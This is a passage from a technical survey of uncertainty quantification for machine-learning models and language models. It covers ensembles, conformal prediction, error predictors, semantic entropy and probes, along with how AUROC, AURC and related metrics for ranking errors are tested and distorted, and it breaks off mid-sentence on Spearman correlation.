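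The networks should predict similar values near the training data. Where examples are sparse, each network's output depends more on its starting weights, so the predictions spread out. Hirschfeld and colleagues used 16 networks. They also tried training each network on a random quarter of the molecules, and saving copies of a single network at intervals during its training, which takes much less computation.

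For classifiers, one can measure disagreement by the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I(x) = H[\bar{p}(x)] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m(x)]$$

If both networks in a two-network ensemble give a scan a 50% chance of disease, the average prediction and each network's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the mean entropy of the networks, so it is 0. If one network gives 0% and the other 100%, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information measures only epistemic uncertainty, whereas the entropy of the average also includes aleatoric uncertainty. A clinic that sorted its queue by mutual information alone would put scans that every network gives about a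 50% chance of disease at the bottom, even though the predicted label for such a scan is wrong about half the time.

Monte Carlo dropout applies the same formulas to repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. It avoids training several networks, but each prediction takes many runs, and the spread depends on how much of the network the designer switches off. Test-time augmentation, which worked better than dropout on Maganti's retinal vessels, applies the formulas to altered copies of the input. Its uncertainty rises when the answer depends on details that a flip or rotation disturbs. The alterations must not change the correct answer, so a handwritten 6 can't be turned upside down.

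None of these methods detects an error that all the predictions share. *Structure-Preserving Excess Gibbs Learning for Multicomponent Phase Equilibria* shows that if every network predicts the true value plus the same bias b(x), the variance is zero however large b(x) is. Systematic mistakes in the training labels could produce such a bias, and adding more networks would not reveal it.

The variance of an ensemble's predictions also leaves out noise, because the networks can predict nearly the same average outcome even when individual outcomes vary widely around it. Adding a variance output to each network supplies the noise term in Kendall and Gal's total variance. A simpler remedy is to add one constant noise variance, estimated on held-out cases, which corrects the scale of the estimates but leaves their order unchanged.

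### Distance from the training data

Another approach skips the predictions and asks how unfamiliar the input is. Hirschfeld and colleagues described each molecule by its fingerprint, a list of the structural fragments it contains, and measured the distance between two fingerprints x and x′ as

$$d(x,x') = -\log_2 \frac{|x \cap x'|}{|x \cup x'|}$$

If two molecules contain 40 distinct fragments in total and share 30 of them, the distance is 0.42. If they share only 10, it is 2. The uncertainty of a new molecule was its average distance to the eight nearest training molecules. One can also measure distance between the network's internal representations of the inputs, since these representations adapt to the task. Tan and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the representations of the training data, and counted an input as uncertain if its representation fell where the mixture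 had low density.

Distance-based uncertainty scores miss errors on inputs close to the training data. In chemistry, for example, two almost identical molecules can behave very differently, which is called an "activity cliff", and a new molecule near one gets a low uncertainty score. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that distance-based methods measure a shift in the data rather than the error of the prediction, and usually need recalibration before their output can serve as an error estimate.

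A Gaussian process builds distance into the prediction itself. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the assumed similarity of the outcomes for two inputs. The variance of its prediction is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_x$$

where k_x lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K holds the similarities among the training inputs, and σ_n² is the noise variance. With a single training example, k(x, x) = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, an input with a similarity of 0.9 to the example has a variance of 1 − 0.81/1.1 = 0.26. At a similarity of 0.1, the variance is 0.99.

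This formula does not include the outcomes of the training examples, so once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on how well the model predicted their outcomes. Exact Gaussian processes are slow to train, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. Hirschfeld and colleagues also tested hybrids in which a neural network learned the representation, and a Gaussian process or a random forest (a collection of decision trees) used it to make the prediction and estimate the uncertainty. Even in these hybrids, a standard Gaussian process took too long to train, so they used an approximate version.

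### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into intervals with a guaranteed interval coverage. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, set out the standard procedure. One sets aside N calibration cases that played no part in training and computes for each the ratio of its error to its uncertainty:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - f(x_i)|}{u(x_i)}$$

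Sorting the ratios from smallest to largest and taking the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, gives q̂. The interval for a new case, f(x) ± q̂u(x), then misses the true value with a probability of at most α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th smallest ratio, and the interval contains the true value with a probability between 90% and 91%. The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) observe in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* that it weakens for compounds drawn from a different distribution.

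If u(x) is 1 for every input, every interval has the same width. A weather service whose 90th smallest error was 3 degrees would issue every forecast as "plus or minus 3 degrees", which satisfies the guarantee but does not indicate which forecasts to check. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* likewise notes that a very large, uniform uncertainty gives good coverage, so one has to judge the width of the intervals too. If u(x) varies, the width varies with it. But the procedure multiplies every u(x) by the same q̂, so ranking the cases by width gives the same order as ranking them by u(x).

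Conformalised quantile regression learns the ends of the interval directly. For 90% intervals, one trains a network to output a lower limit that 5% of outcomes fall below and an upper limit that 95% fall below. The training uses the pinball loss, which for a quantile τ and a proposed limit q is

$$\ell_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

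At τ = 0.95, an outcome one degree above the limit adds 0.95 to the loss, while an outcome one degree below adds 0.05. Minimizing this loss raises the limit until only about one outcome in twenty exceeds it. The two limits are far apart for inputs whose outcomes vary widely.

Learned limits are seldom exactly right, so the conformal step corrects them. For each calibration case, it computes how far the true value lies outside the limits, counting the distance as negative if the value lies inside. It then takes q̂ from these numbers as before and moves both limits outwards by q̂. Suppose the limits are 14 and 16 degrees for a settled day and 10 and 18 for a stormy one. If q̂ is 0.5, the intervals become 3 and 9 degrees wide. This difference in width comes entirely from the quantile network, and can be wrong wherever the network had few examples.

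Ho and colleagues let q̂ depend on the input. They first divided the inputs into classes, each with its own q̂, but this brought only modest gains. They then trained a small network to output a value of q for each atom's surroundings. Exact coverage for every kind of input is impossible when the inputs can vary without limit, so they gave up the coverage guarantee and trained the network to match the sizes of the observed errors, with extra weight on the large ones. They report that the correlation between uncertainty and error improved by an order of magnitude on simulations of crystals, surfaces and molecules.

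### A second model for the first model's errors

By that stage the method has become an error predictor, a second model that estimates how wrong the first one will be. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, define its target as the expected loss given the input:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid X = x\right]$$

Here ℓ measures loss, so g(x) is the expected error. Nobody can observe g(x), but one can run the first model on cases with known answers, record the realised loss on each, and train the second model to predict that loss from the input. This is ordinary regression with noisy targets. The accounting system discussed later uses a predictor of this kind.

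The second model's uncertainty estimate rises on inputs that resemble the first model's recorded failures. The second model can therefore detect systematic mistakes that an ensemble would miss because all the ensemble's members make them. But it needs enough failures to learn from, which can be a problem when the first model is accurate, and it has no basis for predicting kinds of failure missing from its training cases.

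For classifiers, Vasilyev and colleagues propose instead using the label probabilities from any good classifier to compute the expected loss of the first model's label. They compared both approaches on CIFAR-10, starting with a weak first model whose average loss was 1.30. Using probabilities from a much stronger classifier, they estimated the loss with an average error of 0.28. The best regression model, built on features that a classifier had already learned, had an average error of 1.09, and two regression models trained from scratch had average errors of 2.36 and 2.77. If these errors are relative to the realised losses, as the paper's description implies, always estimating a loss of zero would have given an average error of 1.30, lower than that of either model trained from scratch.

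An operator who had a classifier as good as the strong one would probably use it to label the images in the first place. The strong classifier's advantage also wasn't robust, since the average error rose from 0.28 to 1.71 after temperature scaling.

### How the methods rank

Hirschfeld and colleagues compared many of these methods in 2020 on five sets of molecules, four standard benchmarks and one synthetic set. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each method's uncertainties ranked its errors. The correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. No method was best on all five sets, and some correlations were negative. For mean-variance estimation, the correlation averaged about 0.65 on the synthetic set but about 0.1 on measurements of lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. On the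 synthetic set, the quarter of predictions with the lowest uncertainty had a root-mean-square error 75% below that of the whole test set, but on lipophilicity the least uncertain quarter had a higher error than the whole set.

The data may be part of the explanation. Hirschfeld and colleagues note that lipophilicity measurements are noisy and span a narrow range, which leaves little for any method to rank. However, they found no property of a data set that reliably predicted failure, and they recommended a neural network joined to a random forest only as a reasonable first attempt.

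More recent comparisons still have no overall winner. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, tested eleven methods on 22 data sets about how the body absorbs and processes drugs. They trained over 1.8 million models to average out the effect of how the data were divided. An ensemble of ten networks with dropout had the best average rank for accuracy, Brier score and interval quality, but statistical tests could not distinguish it from the other four kinds of ensemble. With a single division of the data and a single training run, the method with the best Brier score matched the overall leader only 20.4% of the time. Many published claims that one method beats another are based on little more than one such comparison.

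Fredsgaard and colleagues also found that LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had the best interval score on three of the nine data sets with numerical outcomes, although it used one constant error estimate per data set. On four of the nine, the models predicted logarithms, so a constant error bar widens with the predicted value once converted back. The interval score is better for narrow intervals that contain the true value, so an accurate model can do well with intervals of equal width. The study did not test how well the uncertainties ranked the errors, and an uncertainty that is the same for every case cannot rank them.

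In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested how well models' stated uncertainty ranks their errors. They gave seven recent language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, between 30 and 1,000 example molecules, then asked for the property of a new one and a standard deviation. On the three data sets that the models had apparently not memorised, the Spearman correlation between the stated uncertainty and the error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46. Conventional methods trained on the same molecules, including a Gaussian process, random forests and ensembles, did about as well, so the ranking of errors on molecules is still weak six years after Hirschfeld and colleagues' study. Each correlation comes from 150 molecules and has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so small differences between methods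 mean little.

Studies have made it clearer when each kind of method works. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* found that networks trained to output a variance or quantiles ranked errors well on data like the training data, but their uncertainty estimates did not respond when the data shifted. Dropout and random forests ranked errors less well but could signal unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble of mean-variance networks did both well but needed much more computation. Tan and colleagues had found a similar division on simulated atoms, where ensembles were the better choice outside the training data.

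Which estimate tracks error better also depends on how the model was trained. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) compared models trained only on accurate calculations with models that first learned from less accurate ones that took less computation. For energies similar to the training data, without the extra training, the noise estimate had a Spearman correlation with the squared error of 0.31, and the estimate of model uncertainty had one of 0.26. With the extra training, these rose to 0.42 and 0.45, reversing the order.

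### Token probabilities and stated confidence in language models

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for language models because their outputs vary in length and many different texts can express the same answer. The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which penalises long answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.60, and fifty give 0.08. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities reduces this problem, but a token's probability still partly reflects the choice of words. A model may assign nearly all its probability to one answer but divide it among five ways to phrase that answer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as confusing linguistic variation with uncertainty about meaning. Token probabilities also miss fluent, predictable mistakes, such as the failing programs to which CodeLlama gave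 an average confidence above 95%.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In a variant called P(True), one asks whether a claim is true or false and uses the probability the model gives to the word "true". Finlay and colleagues explain that a confidence stated before the model reasons can only estimate how often it solves such a problem, while a confidence stated afterwards can take the particular answer into account. They therefore used different training targets for the two. If the model solved a problem in six of eight attempts, the target before reasoning was 0.75 on every attempt, and the target afterwards was 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the two wrong ones. A reviewer choosing among finished answers needs the later estimate, because the earlier one cannot separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

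Stated uncertainties tend to be coarse. Busch and colleagues found a median of only 30 different values among 150 molecules, which leaves many ties wherever the review budget runs out. Stated uncertainties also only partly reflect what a model has memorised. On a fourth data set, which most of the models had partly memorised, both uncertainties and errors were lower for molecules whose values a model could recall, but the difference in uncertainty was smaller than the difference in error.

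### Agreement between sampled answers

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if a separate model judges that each entails the other.

Suppose one asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, and it gives ten differently worded answers. Six of them mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Grouped by meaning, it is

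$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) = 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had meant Canberra, but also if all ten had meant Sydney. Semantic entropy, like an ensemble, can't detect an error when all the answers agree.

This example uses the discrete version, which counts answers and needs no access to token probabilities. The original version weights each answer by its probability. For long texts, *SeSE* (2025) describes a procedure that breaks the text into claims, asks several questions about each claim and averages the resulting entropies. Each additional sample requires more computation.

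*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks, using Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are no longer recent models. Two scores based on agreement between samples, Deg and EigV, performed best overall, although results varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. Deg is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. In the Australian example, 6² + 3² + 1² = 46 of the 100 pairs agree, so Deg is 0.54. EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings, which here is 3. Larger models in the study tended to have lower uncertainty scores, so an old review threshold may no longer fit after an operator switches to a larger model.

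Agreement did much worse in the molecular study. Busch and colleagues asked for each prediction three times and compared the spread of the answers with the models' stated uncertainty. The spread ranked errors better in only 8 of 126 comparisons on data the models had not memorised, but in 24 of 42 on the partly memorised set. The small number of samples may explain some of the difference from the results of Ou and colleagues. The pattern also makes sense if repeated answers agree mainly when the model is recalling a value, since agreement would then help distinguish recalled answers from guesses but would help little in telling good guesses from bad ones.

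### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model as it processes a question or an answer. One collects answers, marks them right or wrong, and records the model's activations h for each. One then fits weights w and a constant b so that

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A probe's uncertainty estimate rises when the activations resemble those that accompanied wrong answers in its training set. Finlay and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models may encode information about their own correctness that does not reliably appear in their responses, which is the argument for reading the activations instead of asking the model for a number. A probe also needs only one run of the model, while semantic entropy needs several.

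Because a probe is an error predictor, it has the same weaknesses as other error predictors. A probe fitted on trivia questions may have learned to recognize difficult trivia from the model's activations, and this may not carry over to contracts or program code. A probe also requires access to those activations, which commercial providers seldom give their customers, so most operators who rent a model have to rely on stated confidence and repeated sampling.

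## How is the link tested when an answer is either right or wrong?

An operator can test any of these scores on cases with known answers. The result depends partly on how the tester marks the answers and summarises the ranking, and both choices have produced misleading figures.

### The test protocol

The test cases must not have been used to build the model or the uncertainty score. Each output needs a label, right or wrong, that does not depend on the score. The tester also has to fix the score's formula and settings before seeing the labels, or they could easily pick whichever variant happens to fit those cases. The tester then sorts the cases from most to least uncertain and compares that order with a random order and with the ideal order, in which every wrong output comes before every right one.

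Keeping the test cases separate is difficult. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. Lee divided 400 tasks into 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for testing, so that no question template appeared in more than one set. Shortly before the final run, Lee found that five phrases in the agent's hand-written list of synonyms matched 16 of the test tasks and nothing in the other two sets. These phrases could only have come from the test questions. Lee deleted them, but acknowledged that knowledge of the test questions might have shaped earlier design decisions.

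In the final run, a question-routing rule that had helped on the validation set made results worse on the test set because the agent abstained too often. A fitted confidence model also ranked the test answers worse than the hand-weighted rule it was meant to replace.

### Computing the AUROC

The clinic's 100 wrong labels and 900 right ones form 90,000 pairs. Model B gives its higher figure, 40%, to 80 of the wrong labels and 120 of the right ones. The wrong label therefore has the higher uncertainty in 80 × 780 = 62,400 pairs. The two labels tie in 80 × 120 + 20 × 780 = 25,200 pairs, each of which counts as half:

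$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{62{,}400 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 25{,}200}{90{,}000} = 0.833$$

Model C puts the scans in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.833. Under Model A, all 90,000 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Comparing the AUROCs of these three models is fair because they make the same errors. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, warn against comparing AUROCs between systems that give different answers, because one system's errors may be easier to detect than another's. They tested several language models on 455 trivia questions. When the probability of the whole answer was used as the confidence, Qwen3.5 9B had an AUROC of 0.923 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of 0.855. But Qwen answered 25.1% of the questions wrongly and Gemini 6.4%, so choosing between them by AUROC would have meant picking the system with about four times as many errors.

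### Risk-coverage curves

The AUROC does not give the number of errors that get through when people review a certain number of cases. A risk-coverage curve does. It plots the error rate among automated cases, known as the selective risk, against the automated share. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the general definition for a model f and a loss ℓ:

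$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[g(X)\right]}$$

Here g(x) is 1 if the system accepts the model's output for x and 0 if it does not. The denominator is the automated share.

Drawing the curve means accepting the cases one at a time, from least to most uncertain, and recalculating the error rate among the accepted cases after each. When the clinic reviews 200 scans, the automated share is 80%, and the error rate among the automated scans is 10% for Model A and 2.5% for Model B. A's curve is flat at 10%, apart from random variation, because picking scans at random does not change the error rate. B's curve stays at 2.5% up to a share of 80%, then climbs as the doubtful scans are added, reaching 6.7% at a share of 90% and 10% at 100%. The ideal curve stays at zero until the share passes 90%.

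The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets it as the average selective risk over evenly spaced automated shares, or the error rate to expect if someone chose the share at random. It is 0.100 for Model A. For Model B, whose error rate at a share c above 0.8 is 0.4 − 0.3/c, it is

$$0.8 \times 0.025 + \int_{0.8}^{1}\left(0.4 - \frac{0.3}{c}\right)dc = 0.033$$

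Even the ideal order has some area under its curve, because automating every case includes all the errors. For an overall error rate r, this area is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.005 in the clinic. The excess AURC subtracts this area, leaving 0.095 for A and 0.028 for B.

The prediction-rejection ratio measures how far a score has moved from random order towards the ideal. It usually starts from a curve that divides the errors among accepted cases by the number of all cases, as if reviewers corrected everything they received. The area under that curve is 0.050 for random order, 0.020 for Model B and 0.005 for the ideal, so B's ratio is

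$$\frac{0.050 - 0.020}{0.050 - 0.005} = 0.67$$

For right-or-wrong outcomes, this ratio always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives no information beyond the AUROC. Some software uses the error rate among accepted cases instead, which would give 0.71 for B. Ratios from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same curve.

| Order of review | AUROC | Error rate with 80% automated | AURC | Excess AURC | Prediction-rejection ratio |
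|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (random) | 0.5 | 10% | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Models B and C | 0.833 | 2.5% | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |

### How accuracy distorts the AURC

The AURC depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well the score ranks its errors. A model that mislabels half its cases and ranks them perfectly has an AURC of 0.153, which is worse than that of Model A, whose score cannot rank errors at all. Accuracy still affects the result after the ideal area is subtracted, although the subtraction was meant to remove that effect. A random order has an excess of 0.095 when the error rate is 10% and 0.347 when it is 50%.

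In 2023 Jäger and colleagues argued that testers should nevertheless judge the labels and the score together, because the choice of score often affects the labels too. With Monte Carlo dropout, for example, averaging the runs may give a different label from a single run. Their benchmark used the AURC to judge both together. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) agree with joint judgement but reject the AURC, mainly because it gives too much weight to confident errors.

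That weight comes from the denominator. An error on the most confident of 1,000 cases makes the selective risk 100% when one case is automated, 50% when two are, and so on. In total it adds 0.0075 to the AURC, about eleven times as much as an error in the middle of the order. Traub and colleagues divide by the number of all cases instead, which gives the curve described above for the prediction-rejection ratio. The most confident error then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. They call the area under this curve the AUGRC, and show that for right-or-wrong outcomes

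$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where a is the model's accuracy. Raising either the accuracy or the AUROC always improves the result. For Model B it is 0.167 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.020.

The AURC has no such guarantee. Traub and colleagues found that, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, one method had both higher accuracy and better ranking than an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. Most of the harm to its AURC came from a few very confident errors, out of 446 in all, on photographs that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Across six data sets and 13 scores, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the data sets.

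Neither measure suits every operator. An operator who automates only the most confident tenth of cases has good reason to worry about confident errors. Traub and colleagues suggest limiting the area to the range of shares that matters for the application. An operator with a fixed review budget can count the errors left at that budget.

### Scoring the answer and its uncertainty together

The AUROC, the AURC and the AUGRC are the same for Models B and C, because none of them depends on the scale of the uncertainty. Estienne and colleagues consider this a major flaw, since people may read the uncertainty values as probabilities and act on them. Their ECUAS measures (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems) assign penalties to those actions.

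Suppose an accepted error costs 1 and rejecting an output costs γ, somewhere between 0 and 1. A user who takes the uncertainty u as the chance of error should accept the output if u is at most γ. The user then pays γ for each rejected output, 1 for each accepted error and nothing for an accepted right answer. Nobody may know γ when the system is being tested, so ECUAS combines the costs for all values of γ, with weights proportional to γ^(n−1). When n is 1 the weights are equal and, for questions with a very large number of possible answers, the cost of an output is

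$$C_1 = \begin{cases} u^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 1 + (1-u)^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Its average over the test cases is the Brier score plus the error rate. If Models A, B and C answered open questions with the same errors and figures as in the clinic, they would score 0.190, 0.168 and 0.176. B now scores better than C.

The parameter n controls how heavily confident errors count. With n = 0, the penalty is u for a right answer and u − ln u for a wrong one. An error with a stated uncertainty of 1% therefore gets a penalty of 4.6, compared with 2.0 when n is 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. As n grows, the measure approaches the plain error rate.

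In the trivia test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had almost the same AURC (lower is better) with its stated numerical confidence (0.024) as with the probability of its answer (0.025). With n = 0, the answer probability did much better than the stated confidence, scoring 0.272 compared with 0.462.

Traub and colleagues take the opposite view of calibration and criticize the Brier score for mixing it with ranking. The disagreement is about how operators use the uncertainty score. ECUAS is the better test for a clinic that applies a cost-based threshold, such as the 25% in the earlier example, but not for one that reviews a fixed number of scans. Estienne and colleagues accept that their measures may not suit users who set the threshold by experiment and don't need probabilities.

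### Why a perfect score can have a low AUROC

Even a score that gives the exact expected error of each case may have a modest AUROC, because it cannot foresee the realised errors.

Suppose 500 cases carry a 5% chance of error and another 500 carry a 15% chance, and a score gives these figures exactly. On average, the riskier half will contain 75 of the 100 errors and 425 of the 900 right outputs. The higher figure therefore goes to 75% of the wrong outputs and 47.2% of the right ones. With only two figures, the AUROC is half the difference between these percentages plus 0.5:

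$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.472) = 0.64$$

If nothing else about the cases helps to predict errors, no score can do better. The maximum is higher when expected errors vary more across cases, but it is still only 0.83 when they are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

An AUROC of 0.64 may therefore mean that the score misses useful information or that most of the errors are unpredictable. The AUROC alone is not enough to tell which, but another score with a higher AUROC on the same cases would prove that the first score had missed something. A score with a modest AUROC can still be useful. Reviewing 200 cases from the riskier half would catch 30 errors on average, compared with 20 for a random 200.

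### How many errors a test needs

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the number of errors in the test, which is often small. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with w wrong outputs and r right ones, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (w-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (r-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{w\,r}}$$

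With 20 errors among 200 cases and an AUROC of 0.8, the standard error is 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. Most differences between published methods would be smaller than the width of that interval. Adding 1,800 correct outputs to the test would leave the standard error at 0.06. With 100 errors among 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.027.

Two scores can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same outputs, because some of the random variation affects both and cancels out. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) draws 1,000 random samples, with replacement, from the tested responses, computes both AUROCs on each sample, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. This treats the responses as independent, although several may draw on the same source document. Dependence like this can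 greatly affect the interval. Lee's agent answered 23.7 percentage points more tasks correctly than a larger model without the agent's checks. The interval was 11.2 to 37.5 points when Lee resampled individual tasks, but it included zero when Lee resampled whole families of similar questions.

Small tests can also produce very large ratios. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to detect errors in an ensemble's readings of medical images. They report a 24-fold improvement in AURC on head CT scans, from 0.2174 to 0.0089. Every rejection rate reported for these scans is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 test images and perhaps three errors. The 24-fold figure also compares their method with the weakest alternative. The ordinary ensemble's AURC was 0.0334, less than four times theirs.

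### When the grader makes mistakes

Language models write free text, so testers usually use a program to decide whether each answer matches a reference answer. The AUROC then measures how well the score predicts the program's verdicts, which may be wrong.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what such mistakes do. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes have no connection with the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

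$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.80, a true AUROC of 0.83 is measured as 0.75. Every score shrinks towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so their order is still correct if the test is large enough.

The ranking fails if the grader's mistakes and the score both depend on the same thing, such as answer length. Suppose a model gives 500 long answers and 500 short ones and gets 20% of each wrong. Length is then unrelated to error, so a score that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks half of the correct long answers as wrong, 75% of the answers marked wrong will be long, compared with a third of those marked right, and the same score will have a measured AUROC of 0.71.

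ROUGE-L, a common grader, can mark a correct answer wrong because it is long. It finds the longest run of words, in order but with gaps allowed, that an answer shares with the reference. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital is Canberra" scores 0.40, and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29. With a pass mark of 0.3, the longer answer counts as wrong. The probability of a whole answer also falls as it gets longer, so an uncertainty estimate based on that probability can agree with the ROUGE-L grade even when both are wrong.

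Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders, using eight uncertainty methods, four models and four sets of questions. Counting an answer's words or characters did about as well as the real uncertainty methods when the grader compared words or their numerical representations, but came last when another language model judged the answers. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most.

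The choice of grader can have a large effect on published figures. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested perplexity (a score based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens) on questions that people had typed into Google. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L as the grader and 0.584 with a language model as the judge. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that percentage is relative to the lower figure. Relative to 0.852, the drop is about 31%. Semantic entropy fell only from 0.836 to 0.729, which moved it from fourth place to first among six methods. For a Llama model on the same questions, perplexity's AUROC hardly changed (0.709 and 0.700), so the size of the distortion depends on how a model phrases its answers.

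A language model also makes mistakes as a judge. *The Illusion of Progress* checked 200 answers by hand and found that the judge agreed with people much better than ROUGE did, but the sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, which probably exaggerates the gap. Santilli and colleagues warn that the judge's mistakes may correlate with the uncertainty score if the same model produces both the judgments and the score. They advise checking any judge against people before using it on a new task. In the trivia test, Estienne and colleagues found the automatic labels wrong so often that they marked all 455 answers by hand, and the corrected labels changed the ranking of the systems.

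### When length predicts errors

The length of a model's output can predict errors even when the grading is sound, because models often write more when a problem is hard. Final answers in mathematics are easy to check, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.965 on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.521 to 0.798 across models.

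Measuring output length takes almost no computation, so a score that takes more should add information beyond length, and some do not. The same paper counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the output of Qwen3-8B. The count had an AUROC of 0.807 on a set of mathematics problems, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, once the effect of length was removed.

*U-Space* (2026) reports a similar result for methods that need extra runs of the model. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, only 0.01 below the best conventional method, which ran the model five times. In a test that controlled for length, length's AUROC fell to 0.524, and the plain entropy of the model's predictions beat three more elaborate methods, including P(True), in eight of nine comparisons. The AUROC of the paper's proposed method fell by only 0.018.

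Testers can control for length by sorting the answers into groups of similar length and computing the AUROC within each. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models work together, did this with four groups. The AUROC of length alone fell from 0.663 to 0.560, and that of the study's own method fell from 0.745 to 0.693, but the ranking of the methods did not change. The study also predicted correctness from length and measured how much each score improved the prediction. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, instead matched true and false answers by length. This lowered the AUROC of length alone to between 0.50 and 0.53.

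Grouping leaves some variation in length within each group, as the figure of 0.560 shows, and it fails when nearly all the answers are the same length. In one data set in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 99.45% of the answers from a Llama 2 model stopped at the limit of 256 tokens, so there were no length groups to compare.

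## How is the link tested when errors have a size?

When a model predicts a quantity, almost every output is at least slightly wrong, so testers check whether u(x) is larger where the error is larger. They usually measure this with the correlation between the uncertainty and the absolute error, which is the error without its sign. Published correlations are often below 0.5. Even an exact uncertainty estimate may score no higher, because each error is a single random draw.

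### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For n cases with uncertainties u_i and absolute errors a_i, whose averages are ū and ā, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar{u})(a_i-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar{u})^2\,\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}}$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

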